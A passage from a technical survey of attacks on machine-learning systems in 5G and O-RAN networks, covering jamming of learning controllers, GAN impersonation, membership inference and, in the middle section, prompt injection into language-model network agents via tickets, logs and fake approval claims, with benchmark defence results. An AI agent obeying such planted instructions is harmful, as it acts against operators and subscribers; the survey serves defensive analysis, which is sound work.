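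They rate the likely harm highest for traffic steering and energy saving, where false readings could cause bad handovers or switch off cells in use. These ratings come from reasoning about six uses of the RIC. The experiment did not send the false readings to a working controller, so it did not measure any loss of service.

The detector is a neural network designed for sequences. It labels each report as normal or suspicious, and the xApps decide how to handle it. False values closer to the real ones were harder to detect. Each check took 40 to 50 milliseconds. The control loop of the KPM version of the interference xApp takes about 56 milliseconds, so adding the check would nearly double that time but keep it well below one second. The check is too slow for an xApp that has to decide every 10 milliseconds.

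The detector would also miss tampering by a malicious xApp, because it checks reports as they arrive from the base stations. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that everything inside the near-real-time RIC is trustworthy, but the malicious xApps in the interference experiments changed the data later, in the database. A follow-up, *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025), turns the detector into a separate xApp but keeps the same assumption. To catch tampering inside the RIC, an operator would need another check between the database and the application that reads from it, or strict rules about which applications may write to the database.

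## Adversarial inputs sent by radio, and attacks on network slicing

A malicious xApp can write an exact value into the shared database, but an attacker with only a phone or a radio transmitter has to send a radio signal or make a phone behave oddly. That attacker cannot be sure what input the model will receive.

### What the radio path does to an alteration

When an xApp alters stored data, the model receives x + δ. When the alteration travels by radio, the receiver measures

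r = h·s + g·δ + n

Here, s is the legitimate signal, δ is what the attacker transmits and n is noise. The factors h and g describe how each path weakens and delays its signal. The attacker chooses δ, but the model receives g·δ, and g depends on the positions of the attacker and the receiver and on everything nearby that reflects radio waves.

Suppose the three-measurement detector from the previous section took samples of the signal as its inputs. Its score was 0.2, and the attacker's alteration lowered it by 0.35, enough to hide the interference. If the path halves the alteration, the score falls only to 0.025 and the detector still reports interference. The attacker can correct this with more power. But if the path reverses the alteration's sign, the score rises to 0.55, and more power raises it further. At 3.5 gigahertz, a common 5G frequency, lengthening the path by about 4 centimetres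 reverses the sign.

*Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) compared several attacks on models that recognize modulation, the way a transmitter encodes bits in a radio wave. An attacker who could alter the input freely had a severe effect, but one who had to transmit the alteration and did not know the model was much less successful. Sensing the spectrum first helped the weaker attacker.

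The model's output stays inside the network, so the attacker also needs a substitute for it. In the radar-sharing scenario of Sagduyu and colleagues, the jammer listens for the acknowledgement that a phone sends when data arrives. It trains a surrogate model on 500 observations to predict whether the next transmission will succeed. The surrogate predicted every success correctly and got 4.8% of the failures wrong. But the simulated jammer and 5G transmitter were 1,010 and 1,000 metres from the radar, with no obstructions, so both received almost the same radar signal. A jammer behind a building would probably predict less accurately.

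With these predictions, the jammer can attack either the data or the short period when the 5G system listens for radar. Sagduyu and colleagues compare the two attacks when the data period is nine times as long as the listening period. With enough energy to jam the data in 20% of time slots, the attacker reduces throughput by 19.08%. Jamming every listening period stops all transmission. On those proportions, it also takes only a little over half as much energy, an advantage that comes from timing rather than the design of the signal.

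### What an ordinary phone can change

Apruzzese and colleagues call their attacker "myopic". The attacker owns one or more phones with valid subscriptions and controls everything those phones do. They know some of the measurements the model uses, perhaps from technical papers, but not the model, its training data or its other inputs. They also cannot see the model's output, because the network combines it with other information before acting. The attacker therefore has to guess which behaviour will cause errors, with little usable feedback.

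They tested this attacker on six models, which they built from published designs and trained on public data.

| Model's task | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assign traffic to slices using records of data sessions | Sends extra packets and junk data | Much worse results for three of the attacker's six phones, little change for the other three |
| Estimate channel quality from other radio reports | Signal strength, packets or bytes | Large errors from false signal strength, none from packets or bytes alone |
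| Forecast channel quality from past reports | Sends one false report a minute | Growing errors, especially when the false report was zero |
| Recognize modulation | Adds noise to some of the 256 signal measurements | Both models failed under strong noise, a neural network sooner than a random forest |
| Divide transmission power among 20 phones | Reports a false position | About 3% better spectral efficiency for the attacker, 3–20% worse for others in the cell |
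| Choose a slice from the network's own indicators | Chooses the hour and day of the request | No effect |

Spectral efficiency is the amount of data carried per unit of spectrum.

In the first case, the attacker could also poison the model without access to the training set. The attacker's six phones made up about 5% of the devices. When at least half of their traffic records were altered, a model retrained on the data performed worse for the whole network. The test used recorded traffic, so it did not measure how a working network would respond. Habler and colleagues had earlier described a similar route from phones to the training set but had not tested it.

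Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that five of the six systems are vulnerable, but not all five results show a weakness in machine learning. The power-allocation model's output was correct for the false position it received. An engineer's formula would have made the same mistake, so this is a case of false data rather than an adversarial input. The strong random noise in the modulation test is close to plain jamming. The channel-quality forecast is a better example, because the model keeps learning as reports arrive. Its errors accumulated over ten minutes, whereas a false report would drop out of a simple average of the last 30 readings after 30 seconds.

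There is no comparison of these attacks with jamming at equal power, and for most of them such a comparison would mean little. A phone uses no more power to report a false position than a true one. The attacker's cost depends on the number of phones and subscriptions, and some phones may prove useless for the attack.

The best protection was to avoid inputs that a phone can control. The sixth model resisted attack because its decisions depended on indicators that only the network could set. Removing the attacked measurement from the second model stopped the attack and lowered accuracy by about 1% or less. Adversarial training also worked on that model, but both defences require the operator to guess what the attacker will change. Defensive distillation did not protect the first model.

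### Passing as a legitimate device

Sagduyu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who wants access to somebody else's network slice. The simulated base station uses a neural network to recognize an authorized device by its radio signal. The attacker imitates that signal with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces imitations, and the discriminator classifies signals as real or imitated.

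The attacker puts the generator in a transmitter and the discriminator in a separate receiver. The imitations travel over the air during training, so the generator learns to allow for the effects of the radio path and the hardware. The base station accepted 60.6% of the imitations when the real device's signal was half as strong as the noise, 66.6% when the two were equally strong, and 90% when the signal was twice as strong.

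These rates probably overstate the danger. The base station's model had learned to tell the authorized device from random signals, which it did without error, but not from other phones, so a different 5G phone might have passed the same test without a GAN. The simulation also leaves out the 5G core's cryptographic check of each subscriber, so passing the radio check would not be enough to open a data session on a normal network.

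As a defence, the base station refuses a few legitimate requests, choosing those it is most confident about. The refusals mislead the attacker about which signals the base station accepts. Refusing 1% reduced the attacker's success rate from 90% to 68.2%, and refusing 5% reduced it to 59.4%. Further refusals made little difference. Sagduyu and colleagues say they ran this test with the weakest signal, but the starting rate of 90% matches the rate for the strongest. The defence seems to have reduced the attacker's success rate to roughly that seen in poor radio conditions.

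Comparing a jammer with an impostor at equal power is not useful here either, because a jammer denies service while an impostor obtains it. But an impostor could also deny service to others by making many requests. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (2021) describes an attacker who uses fake slice requests to take up capacity. The main target was a reinforcement-learning controller, but the attack also worked against other ways of allocating slices, so flooding is a conventional attack by the replacement test.

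### Why a controller that keeps learning is a different target

A slicing controller's mistake can affect later requests, whereas a classifier's mistake need not affect its answer to the next input. If the controller gives resource blocks to the wrong request for ten time slots, those blocks are unavailable to requests that arrive in the meantime. If the controller is still learning, the result of the mistake also changes how it acts later.

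Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, attacked a controller that uses Q-learning. This method keeps a table of values, one for each combination of state s and action a, and updates it after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate and γ discounts future rewards. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The jammer cannot access the table, but a jammed request fails and earns a reward of zero.

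Suppose granting a certain request normally earns a reward of 4, the learning rate is 0.1, as in the experiment, and future rewards don't count. After ten jammed attempts, the value of that action falls from 4 to about 1.4. Ten successful attempts then raise it only to 3.1. If another action now looks better, the controller may seldom try the first one, so its value may take even longer to recover after the jamming stops. This attack poisons the training data by radio and, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger.

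In the simulation, 30 phones competed for 11 resource blocks in time slots of 0.23 milliseconds. The jammer used Q-learning too. It observed which blocks were free, chose some to jam and counted the failure notices that phones sent back. It only had to detect these notices, not decode them. Shi and colleagues compared it with a greedy jammer, which maximized only the immediate effect, and with one that picked blocks at random. All three could jam the same number of blocks.

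The table shows the largest drop in average reward, as a share of the normal reward, and how many slots the average took to return to normal after the attack.

| Blocks jammed | Drop, learned | Drop, greedy | Drop, random | Recovery, learned | Recovery, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 33% | 1,038 | 1,197 |
| 2 | 59% | 52% | 49% | 1,191 | 1,233 |
| 3 | 65% | 56% | 60% | 1,548 | 1,170 |
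| 4 | 66% | 59% | 68% | 2,086 | 1,180 |
| 5 | 90% | 58% | 75% | 2,038 | 1,202 |

The learned jammer usually did more damage than the random one, except with four blocks. The greedy jammer did the least damage with larger budgets because it was predictable, and the slicing controller learned to work around it. The controller's ability to learn therefore also gave the network some protection.

Shi and colleagues emphasize the damage that remains after the jamming stops, but their measure, the average reward over the previous 1,000 slots, exaggerates it. Even if the controller returned to normal immediately, this average would take 1,000 slots to recover, rising in a straight line. The total shortfall during that time would be 1,000 times half the initial drop. For the learned jammer with five blocks, that is 1,357, so the averaging alone would produce about 96% of the reported total of 1,410.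 In the slowest recovery, which took 2,086 slots, the controller accounts for about 1,086, or a quarter of a second.

The lasting effect also depends on the controller learning while in service. An xApp that a supplier has trained offline, like the one in Lacava and colleagues' backdoor experiment, does not change its parameters during operation. Jamming can still disrupt its service, but would affect what it has learned only if the operator later retrained it on records from the attack.

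The study tests three defences. The controller can stop learning when its average reward falls by 10%, or choose at random among actions that are nearly as good as the best. Phones can also send their failure notices on unjammed blocks, so that the jammer miscounts. In a smaller network with five blocks, two of them jammed, combining all three defences reduced the total shortfall from 418 to 321. Random jamming caused a shortfall of 308, so the defences removed most of the advantage the jammer had gained by learning. With only one block jammed, the defences raised the shortfall slightly, from 253 to 267.

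### Broken service guarantees

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, measured violations of the service-level agreement (SLA), because a lower reward does not show whether customers received the service they had paid for. The SLA is the operator's promise about matters such as throughput and reliability. They cite as predecessors Shi and colleagues' attack and a 2024 attack by Ergu and colleagues on reinforcement-learning resource allocation in O-RAN. In a follow-up on vehicle networks, Ergu and colleagues altered the controller's observations, which led to poor allocation of blocks, lower data rates, longer delays and less reliable service. Tashman and Cherkaoui's attacker cannot alter the observations, because the base station keeps them internally, so it uses jamming to attack the reward.

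The simulated base station has 11 resource blocks and three slices. To meet its SLA, a slice must average at least 80% of its normal data rate over the last 20 time slots and have a minimum share of its requests served.

| Slice | Blocks needed | Chance of a request per slot | Minimum share served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile broadband | 5 | 60% | 85% |
| Very low delay | 3 | 40% | 95% |
| Machine-type devices | 1 | 30% | 80% |

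The attacker can jam five blocks, enough to disrupt either the broadband slice or both of the others. Its reward is the number of failed transmissions. Attacking the two smaller slices causes an average of 0.7 failures per slot, compared with 0.6 for broadband, and the attacker learned to prefer the smaller ones. These two had high and nearly equal rates of SLA violations, while the broadband slice had very few. Tashman and Cherkaoui graph the rates but do not state the percentages. A second graph, of the recovery, shows persistently high violation rates in all three slices during the attack, which does not fit the first result.

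After the jamming stopped, the broadband slice recovered fastest of the three. The controller's reward eventually returned to the level of a controller that had never been attacked. The study describes the recovery period as "nonnegligible" but does not give its length in time slots.

The low-delay slice's guarantee is easy to break even without a learned attack. The slice makes about eight requests in 20 slots, so a single failure leaves 87.5% of them served, below the required 95%. A jammer that hit one request in every 20-slot window could keep the slice below its guarantee almost constantly. Tashman and Cherkaoui did not test a random jammer with the same budget, so their results do not show how much the attacker gained from learning.

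In the replacement test, a fixed rule that always served all three slices would work well in normal conditions, because they need only nine of the 11 blocks. During the attack it would suffer the same violations as the learned controller, because the controller chooses only which slices to serve and cannot move them to unjammed blocks. Any harm specific to learning would appear afterwards. With the fixed rule, the violations would end once the last jammed request dropped out of the 20-slot window. Violations that continued longer would come from what the controller had learned during the attack, but the study does not separate these from violations caused by jammed requests still in the window.

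### Jamming guided by the network's own analytics

A jammer can get information about the network's activity from the operator instead of inferring it from radio signals. In *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder*, the attacker controls an authorized consumer of Y1 analytics, either as an insider or by compromising the consumer's software. Every second, the consumer receives measurements for the whole cell and forwards them to a nearby jammer. The attacker needs no access to the RIC.

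The simpler version jams whenever the cell's downlink data rate exceeds a threshold. The test used one base station and one device, which received data at 4 megabits per second about three-quarters of the time. Continuous jamming reduced the data rate by 45.4%, while the threshold jammer reduced it by 40.5% and transmitted only 73% of the time. A random jammer that transmitted 56% of the time reduced the rate by 23.4%. If its effect grew in proportion to its transmission time, the random jammer would have reduced the rate by about 30% when transmitting 73% of the time.

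A second version uses clustering, a method that groups similar measurements without labelled examples, to recognize the busiest periods and jam only those. The next table compares this version with random jamming when both transmit for the same amount of time. Traffic varied between idle and 4 megabits per second.

| Share of time spent jamming | Data-rate drop, random | Data-rate drop, busiest periods only |
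|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| 15% | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 11.9% | 18.1% |

The advantage is clear at the larger budgets but negligible at 10%. The random jammer did not consistently do more damage when it had more time, so chance probably affected the results. The second test also leaves out the threshold jammer. A threshold of 3 megabits per second would have selected the busiest periods too, so the experiment does not show that the attacker needed clustering.

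This attack is conventional under the replacement test, because the jammer blocks the data and does not mislead any model in the network. The attacker may use machine learning to choose when to transmit, but the target is still not a learned model.

The threshold jammer saved energy by staying silent while the test device was idle, so Y1 data would also be less useful in a busy commercial cell, which has few idle seconds. A nearby jammer could instead listen for transmissions directly, as the attackers do in the simulations by Sagduyu, Shi and their colleagues. The experiment did not compare Y1 data with direct listening, so it is unclear how much benefit the data adds.

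The analytics are still worth protecting because the attacker receives them with valid credentials. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* points out that the Y1 specification does not define detailed auditing of what consumers do after they authenticate. An operator that checked only credentials would see an authorized application receiving the data it had subscribed to.

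## Malicious text in networks managed by language models

Network operators are starting to use language models to read text such as service requests, fault tickets and logs. An attacker who can put a sentence into that text may be able to influence the network without falsifying a measurement or transmitting a signal.

### From a stated goal to a configuration

In intent-based networking (IBN), an operator states the result it wants, called an intent, such as keeping delay below 20 milliseconds in a hospital's network slice. Software translates the intent into measurable targets and device settings, installs them, and then monitors the network and corrects it if it stops meeting the targets.

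Language models mostly help translate requests, because people phrase the same goal in many ways. In *LLM-Enabled NWDAF*, Daniel, Alhussein and colleagues (2026) added a language interface to the analytics function of an open-source 5G core. Staff can ask how often a device changes cells, or tell the system to stop collecting certain events. The software assigns each request to one of seven fixed categories, and it chose the right one 98.43% of the time. Misleading such a classifier can do only limited harm, although stopping event collection would leave the operator with less information.

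Agents have more freedom because they are language models that can call tools, which are programs that fetch data or change settings. *IntAgent* (Soliman, Refaey and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent into the network data analytics function (NWDAF), where it uses live analytics to decide which tools to call.

Some prototypes can also refuse a request. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026), small models receive an intent and a snapshot of a computing cluster, and either produce service targets or reject the intent. The best models rejected up to 98% of invalid intents. But a malicious intent may be valid, so this figure is weak evidence of security.

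Agents that diagnose faults also read text that nobody meant as a request. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) lists tickets, alerts, logs, staff chat and runbooks (written repair procedures) as examples. An unverified user may have written a ticket comment, and a log line may come from a compromised machine.

### Why a hidden instruction differs from an altered number

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to read as one sequence of text:

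a = f([I, D]; θ)

Here I is the operator's request and any standing rules, D is the ticket or log, the brackets join the two texts, and a is the action the model proposes. Training teaches the model to follow I and to treat D as information, but nothing in the calculation enforces this. If D contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it.

This attack is called prompt injection. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, where the instruction is in a document, record or tool result that the model reads later.

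The numerical attacks on the interference xApp used gradients to push an input across a decision boundary, but an attacker can write a hidden instruction as an ordinary sentence, without gradients. Limiting how much an input can change is also a less useful defence here, because adding the word "not" can reverse an order.

Checks for impossible values don't help against injected instructions, which may be normal English sentences. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026), a position paper, argues that conventional input validation has difficulty detecting such instructions. It also warns that future networks may run many agents on one shared model, so a weakness in that model would affect them all.

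The two techniques can overlap, because attackers can also use gradients to search for strings of characters that influence a language model. An intent-based system may be exposed to both. In *Secure AI/ML-based Control in Intent-based Management System*, Ericsson researchers studied numerical attacks on the learned models that carry out intents.

An instruction hidden in a ticket counts as an attack on a learned model under the replacement test, because it works only if a model interprets the whole text. A fixed program that copies the device name and alarm code from the ticket would ignore an instruction in the comments.

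### Hidden instructions in tickets and logs

*NetInjectBench* measures how often such instructions lead to unsafe actions. In each trial, an agent receives a legitimate task, a list of tools and one piece of text, such as a ticket or log, and then proposes a single tool call. Of the 130 scenarios, 40 contain no attack, 40 contain a crude instruction to ignore the rules, and 40 contain a more plausible deception, such as a false claim that a manager has approved a change. In the other 10, a change really has approval and the agent should make it.

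Shayoni and colleagues ran these scenarios on three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 240 trials with an attack.

| Defence | What it does | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs whatever the model proposes | 82.50% |
| Safety prompt | Adds safety rules to the instructions | 25.63% |
| Self-Reminder | Repeats safety reminders | 21.67% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 18.33% |
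| Second model call | Judges the proposal without seeing the untrusted text | 10.00% |
| Fixed block | Never allows a configuration change | 5.00% |
| Policy gate | Checks the proposal against a trusted approval record | 0.00% |

The 25.63% figure doesn't fit the stated 240 trials, because it would mean 61.5 cases. It matches 41 cases out of 160, which is the number of trials for two models. It is therefore unclear whether the safety prompt or Self-Reminder works better, though many unsafe actions clearly still occur with either one.

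The fixed block also stopped every approved change, so an operator could not use it on an agent that needs to make changes. The policy gate allowed all the approved changes. It lets a configuration change through only if the approval record lists the same tool, device and configuration patch, and the maintenance window is open. Text in a ticket saying that a manager has approved a change does not alter the record.

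Shayoni and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot edit that record, so the zero mostly confirms that the gate works as designed and is little evidence of how well the models resist deception. The agent still did something useful in 99.17% of the attack trials, but this is probably because the gate can replace an unsafe proposal with a harmless action such as opening a ticket.

The 82.5% figure is also a poor estimate for the strongest current models. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studied hidden instructions in synthetic security logs and reports that production-class models now largely resist the direct ones. Operators may still prefer small models that they can run cheaply on their own servers. *6G Needs Agents* (2026) warns that compressed models may behave less predictably under attack, and calls for tests designed for telecommunications agents.

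*NetInjectBench* covers only the first tool call. In a longer task, an agent might safely fetch a log, find an instruction inside it and obey that instruction in the next step. Shayoni and colleagues leave this case to future work.

An operator could also try to detect hidden instructions before the agent acts on them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined detectors that read a model's internal activations, using about 23,000 agent runs per model. The standard detectors had partly learned to recognize the kind of conversation in which injections appeared, so they raised alarms over harmless text. Training them on closely matched harmless examples greatly reduced the false alarms, but in new applications these detectors missed more attacks, especially those written as plain text. A detector trained on one operator's tickets could likewise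 miss more attacks in another's.

### Malicious intents sent with a stolen key

An attacker may instead send requests through the normal interface. Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* reports on a 2026 study by the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs. The study assumes that the attacker has stolen an API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself, and mixes malicious intents with routine updates.

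The researchers created 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. They wrote 20 basic attacks and nine variants of each. One variant discards the same traffic as the original by a different method and reduces the logging. To represent ambiguous cases, they relabelled 40 malicious intents as benign and 90 benign ones as malicious. They arranged the data so that malicious intents arrived at a steady average pace, at random, more often over time or less often.

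The detectors examine up to six consecutive requests and flag suspicious runs for a person to review. The supervised detector learned from labelled examples and caught between 75% and 96% of the runs that contained a malicious intent, depending on the arrival pattern. The unsupervised detector learned only from normal activity. It caught more than any other method in three of the four patterns, but missed about a third of the malicious runs when attacks came at a steady pace. An attacker who knew about this detector would presumably send attacks at a steady pace.

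An earlier detector that classifies one request at a time caught roughly 50% to 60% of malicious cases. The comparison may overstate the new detectors' advantage, because a run can contain several malicious intents and a detector needs to catch only one. A detector that catches 55% of single malicious requests will catch at least one of two about 80% of the time if its errors are independent.

The relabelling puts the older detector at a further disadvantage. If the basic attacks and their variants make up all the malicious text, there were 200 malicious intents before the relabelling and 250 afterwards. Ninety of those 250 have benign text. A detector that recognized all the malicious text but nothing else would catch 160 of the 250, or 64%, which is not far above the older detector's result.

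The detection rates also mean little without the number of false alarms, which Help Net Security does not give. If the 1,100 intents, 250 of them malicious, arrived in random order, about 79% of six-request runs would contain at least one malicious intent. A detector that flagged every run would catch all of these, but reviewers would still have to read every request.

A more basic weakness of constructed data is that the detectors may have learned the researchers' habits. The team checked for obvious giveaways with a list of 88 telling words, which caught only about 10% of the malicious intents. The detectors are therefore unlikely to rely on simple vocabulary clues, but they could still rely on sentence patterns or the invented timing. *NetInspector* (2026) criticizes earlier intent datasets because their rigid templates let models learn surface patterns. The 1,100 intents also don't show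 how often the detectors would interrupt legitimate work at a real operator.

The study assumes the attacker already has a stolen key, so it does not show how easily an attacker could get one or what requests the key would permit. The experiments also do not go beyond detection. Help Net Security lists denial of service and redirected traffic among the possible consequences, but the researchers did not measure any effect on a network.

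This attack fails the replacement test. *Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (2026) describes a translator that uses fixed rules and a table of equivalent terms. That translator would turn an intent submitted with a stolen credential into a policy, just as a language model would, so the attack is a conventional misuse of the credential. The attack would depend on the language model only if the attacker chose wording that the model misinterprets.

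Other attacks on intent systems are conventional for similar reasons. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (Izuazu, Bensalem and Jukan, 2025) describes an attacker who alters an intent on its way to the network. A properly deployed integrity check should reveal the change. *Exploiting Intent-Flow State Vulnerabilities in Intent-Based Networking* (Yan, Kim and colleagues) describes attacks on software bugs that let the recorded state of an intent differ from the rules installed in the network.

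The EU project MARE, described in *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026), would authenticate users and tie every intent to a verified identity. This would make it harder to submit an intent under a false name, but someone who stole a valid key would still pass as its owner. An honest engineer's agent could also still obey a malicious instruction in a ticket written by someone else.

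### Checks between the model and the network

One defence is to let the model that reads tickets return a diagnosis but not change anything, while a separate program uses trusted records to decide which actions to allow. The policy gate in *NetInjectBench* enforces this separation at execution time. Looking up an approval should take milliseconds, whereas checking with a second model adds another full model call.

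The separation doesn't protect the diagnosis. A hidden instruction could cause the agent to dismiss a real security alert, and an operator may not require approval for dismissing alerts. It could also cause the agent to recommend the wrong repair, which a person then approves.

A second defence is to validate the generated configuration before installing it. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) notes that existing systems rely on configuration analysis tools such as Batfish to do this. The paper also investigates whether the model's uncertainty can give an early warning. This might help with ambiguous requests, but a model could be confident about a clearly worded malicious one.

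Validation can enforce only the rules that somebody has written down. *NetInspector* includes cases in which a new rule for one group overrides a block on the larger group that contains it. A validator can reject that change if it has a rule that the block must stay. If someone uses a stolen key to request a permitted but harmful reduction in a slice's capacity, the configuration may pass every check.

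The model should not be the only judge of whether its answer is feasible. In *SoK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an engine that requested a new option in 45 of 48 cases where none of those offered was suitable. But when given 120 routes that the network could not support, it escalated only four.

They also reviewed 139 groups of papers on network decision systems. Fifty claimed their system was fast enough for a control loop or time budget, but only four had measurements that matched the claim. Timing one request at a time can be badly misleading. In one test, every request met a 10-second limit when sent alone, but none did when about five arrived per second and had to queue.

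Suppose the system takes two seconds to translate and check an intent, and handles one at a time. If five arrive every second, 300 will have arrived after a minute and the system will have finished 30. The last of the remaining 270 will wait about nine minutes. Extra validation lengthens every wait in the queue, so Li and colleagues want researchers to measure the complete path under load.

Human approval takes minutes at best, and can take hours if the right engineer is asleep or the change has to wait for a maintenance window. That delay is acceptable for reconfiguring a slice next week but too long for an xApp that must act within a second. For the xApp, an engineer could approve a policy in advance and let conventional software apply it in the fast loop.

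Requiring an engineer to approve configuration changes also gives less protection if the engineer sees only the agent's summary, because the instruction that misled the agent may have shaped the summary too. The engineer needs to see the exact change and the original request.

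## Model inversion, membership inference and model copying

Poisoning, adversarial inputs and hidden instructions all change what a network does. An attacker can also leave the network running normally and use its models to learn about subscribers or the models themselves.

### Three attacks on a movement predictor

Suppose an operator trains a model on subscribers' movements so that the network can prepare handovers early. The model takes the last five cells a phone has used and the time of day, and gives each neighbouring cell a probability of being next. An attacker who can query this model might try model inversion, membership inference or model copying.

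| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | A cell of interest, such as the one serving a hospital | Routes that typically lead to it |
| Membership inference | One subscriber's complete trace | Whether the operator trained on that trace |
| Model extraction | Many inputs and the model's answers to them | A working copy of the predictor |

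Wu, Cui and colleagues warn in *Inference Attacks* (2024) that researchers use the names of these attacks inconsistently. Some papers use "model inversion" for guessing a missing fact about one known person, while others use it only for reconstructing training data. The survey also describes property inference, which reveals a fact about the whole training set, such as its ratio of men to women.

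Stealing the database is a separate attack from extracting data through a model. A malicious xApp that finds old movement records in the SDL gets the exact records, whether or not anyone has trained a model on them. Access controls on the database can stop this theft, but they do not stop leakage through the model, which can continue after the operator has deleted the data. *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a company shares data for training and the finished model later passes to someone the company does not trust. Its authors work for Rakuten, Nokia and Qualcomm, and it does not represent the O-RAN Alliance's position.

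They also point out that O-RAN does not normally handle subscribers' identities, which stay in the core network. But a trace without a name can still identify someone, because anyone who knows where a subscriber lives and works can look for the trace that connects the two places at the right times of day.

### Searching for the input that fits an answer

One form of model inversion, associated with Fredrikson and colleagues, searches for the input that makes the model most confident in a chosen answer:

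x̂ = the x that maximizes f_c(x) − λR(x)

Here f_c(x) is the model's confidence that the next cell is c. R(x) measures how implausible the input is, for example because the route jumps between distant cells, and λ sets the weight of R(x). A white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the confidence with respect to the input. PGD uses the same calculation to mislead a model, but here the attacker does not have to stay close to an original input. A black-box attacker can change part of the route, query the model again and keep the change if the confidence rises.

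In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used such a trial-and-error search to invent shopping records with 600 yes-or-no entries. The search took an average of 156 queries per record.

The route the search finds is typical of the chosen answer and need not belong to any real person. If a thousand commuters reach a station by several roads, the best-scoring input may mix features of many journeys. When Shokri and colleagues inverted a model that sorts photographs into ten categories, the resulting images were unrecognizable, and the best of them vaguely resembled an average of a category's pictures.

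How much a model's answer reveals about a person depends heavily on how many people's data it reflects. If a rural cell serves one farmhouse, the typical route to that cell is the household's own route. An operator could reduce this risk by merging the data for rarely used cells before training.

Another form of inversion fills in a missing part of a real input. Wu and colleagues cite Fredrikson and colleagues, who inferred a patient's genotype from part of a medical record, using a model trained on similar records. An attacker who knows four of a subscriber's last five cells and the movement predictor's output could try every possible value for the missing cell and keep the one that best explains the output.

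Shokri and colleagues object that this is not necessarily a leak of training data. If most people who leave a stadium by the north gate take the same train, an attacker can use an accurate model to infer which train a person is likely to take, even if that person was never in the training set. Deleting one subscriber's records would not protect that subscriber from the inference, because the pattern holds across the population.

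### Rebuilding data from a federated update

Federated learning keeps raw data at the base station, but the model updates can reveal it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a malicious central server that reconstructs the participants' data.

A simple load forecaster shows how this can work. Suppose it multiplies past load readings x by weights w and adds an offset b, and a base station trains it on a single example with the true answer y. The error is e = w·x + b − y, and the loss is e². The gradients are

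∂L/∂w = 2e·x  and  ∂L/∂b = 2e

The server can recover x exactly, without queries or a search, by dividing the first by the second, provided the error is not zero. For example, if the gradients for three weights are −0.12, −0.42 and −0.24 and the gradient for the offset is −0.6, the past loads were 20%, 70% and 40%.

A real update usually covers many examples. In the simple forecaster, the same division then gives only a weighted average of their readings. For a neural network, the attacker can search for invented examples that would have produced the same update:

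min over x′, y′ of ‖∇L(θ; x′, y′) − g‖²

Here g is the gradient that the base station sent. The search becomes harder as the number of examples grows, because many different sets of readings can produce nearly the same gradient. It is also harder if the base station trains for several steps before sending anything. A station therefore exposes more if it sends an update after every few readings than if it sends updates once a day.

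*Secure Federated Learning in 5G Mobile Networks* adds that the number of examples can be sensitive too. Participants often report it so that the server can give more weight to those with more data. If each example is one handover, the number shows how busy the site was.

### Membership inference with shadow models

Models often give more confident answers for the examples they trained on than for new ones. Membership inference uses this difference. Shokri and colleagues' method teaches a second model to recognize it:

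1. The attacker collects or invents data similar to the target's training data.
2. The attacker trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target, and records which examples each of them trained on.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training examples and with examples it has not seen, and labels the answers "in" or "out".
4. An attack model learns to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers.
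5. The attacker queries the real target with the subscriber's record and gives its answer to the attack model.

A shadow model resembles the surrogate in an evasion attack, but the attacker uses it to learn how a model behaves on its own training data. The shadow model does not need to copy the target's decisions exactly.

One test used location data from Foursquare, an app in which people record the places they visit. Each of 5,010 profiles from Bangkok listed which of 318 areas and 128 types of place the person had visited. A model trained on Google's cloud service sorted people into 30 groups by their habits. The paper gives the model's training set as 1,600 profiles in one passage and 1,200 in another. The attacker trained 60 shadow models.

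The attack found 98% of the people in the training set, and 67.8% of those it identified as members were members. Half of the test profiles belonged to members, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Replacing 10% of the entries in the shadow models' data with random values lowered the 67.8% figure only to 66.6%, so the attacker's data does not need to match the target's exactly.

These rates imply that the attack wrongly labeled about 47% of the non-members as members. Suppose an operator has a million subscribers and trains on 10,000 of them. At the same rates, the attack would correctly label 9,800 subscribers as members and wrongly label about 461,000 others. About 2% of the people it labeled as members would be members, so it would be a poor way to search a whole customer base, although it could add to other evidence about one person.

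The results varied widely between models. The next table shows four of the models trained on Google's service.

| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Share of identified members who were members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether income exceeds $50,000 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Sort shoppers into 2 groups | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Sort people into 30 groups by location | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
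| Sort shoppers into 100 groups | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

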